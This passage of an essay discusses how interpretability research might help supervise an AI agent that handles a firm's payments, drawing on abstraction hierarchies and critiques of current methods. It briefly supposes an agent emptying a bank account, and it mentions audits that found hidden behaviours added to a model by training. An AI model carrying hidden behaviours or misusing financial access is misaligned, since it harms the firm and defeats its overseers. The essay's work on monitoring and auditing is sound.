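The generalized function level would describe processes such as comparing an invoice with an order. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts is a step in this direction because it traces how several neurons together produce an answer, but recalling a fact is much simpler than deciding whether to pay a bill.

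Abstract function is the hardest level to fill. A leak in DURESS upsets the mass balance, but no known quantity in a neural network balances while the reasoning is sound and stops balancing when it goes wrong. One equation in a language model resembles a mass balance. Each layer adds to a running total, so the total after a layer equals the total before it plus whatever the layer added. This equation describes only the arithmetic the computer performs, so it holds both when the agent pays a genuine bill and when it empties the account.

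In unanticipated events, an ecological display relies on laws that still hold. But a neuron's label summarises how the neuron behaved on the text researchers examined, so it might not hold for a very different input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this kind of concern, noting that people want interpretability partly to anticipate novel behaviour in unexpected situations. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' closed models.

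An analyst could also fill in the levels with explanations that merely sound right. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. An analyst building a hierarchy for an AI would need to do the same, because it is easy to give neat answers to how-and-why questions.

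Other researchers doubt that the recent results show much understanding. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure does not necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because someone could know what most parts of a power station do and still have little idea how the station responds to a fault.

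Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on research that should help safety work within about 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. The second aim partly resembles Rasmussen's, though Lindsey does not propose a means-ends hierarchy.

Partial knowledge of a model's internals can be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. A firm could commission such an audit before giving an agent access to its bank account. Once the agent was making payments, detectors based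 on the same research might alert the supervisor to a problem, but the supervisor would still need the accounts to see what the agent was doing with the money.
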